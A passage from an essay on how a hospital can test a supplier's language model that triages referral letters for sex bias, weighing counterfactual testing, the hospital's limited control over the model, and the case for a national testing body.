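She can still produce results by patient group. She could take 400 letters about conditions for which sex should make no difference, change only the patient's sex, and run both versions. If the model changes its answer for 12 letters and treats the woman as less urgent in 10 of them, she would have good reason to hold back the release. A split at least this uneven would happen only about 4 per cent of the time if sex made no difference to the model. The test only finds unequal treatment of letters that are otherwise identical, so it would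 miss a disease that the model fails to recognise because women describe it differently. To find that, she needs real letters and the patients' eventual diagnoses.

Her power to stop a release covers only the hospital's version. If the supplier replaces the underlying model and she knows about it, she can repeat her tests and switch the software off. Her record can list what the supplier refused to disclose, so that clinicians at least know what information the hospital lacks. For a model like this, the duty amounts to testing it carefully before use, with very little control over its training.

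The third argument then applies to the hospital, which has to answer for a model it had no power to shape. Placing the whole duty on the supplier wouldn't solve this, because the supplier may not know that a hospital is using its model to sort referral letters. Hospitals could share the work. Renner and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 65 per cent of 110 French public hospitals already used AI, and many hospitals are likely to adapt the same few language models. A national body could test each of these models once for common medical uses and publish the results by patient group. It would also have much more power than a single hospital to demand information about the training data.
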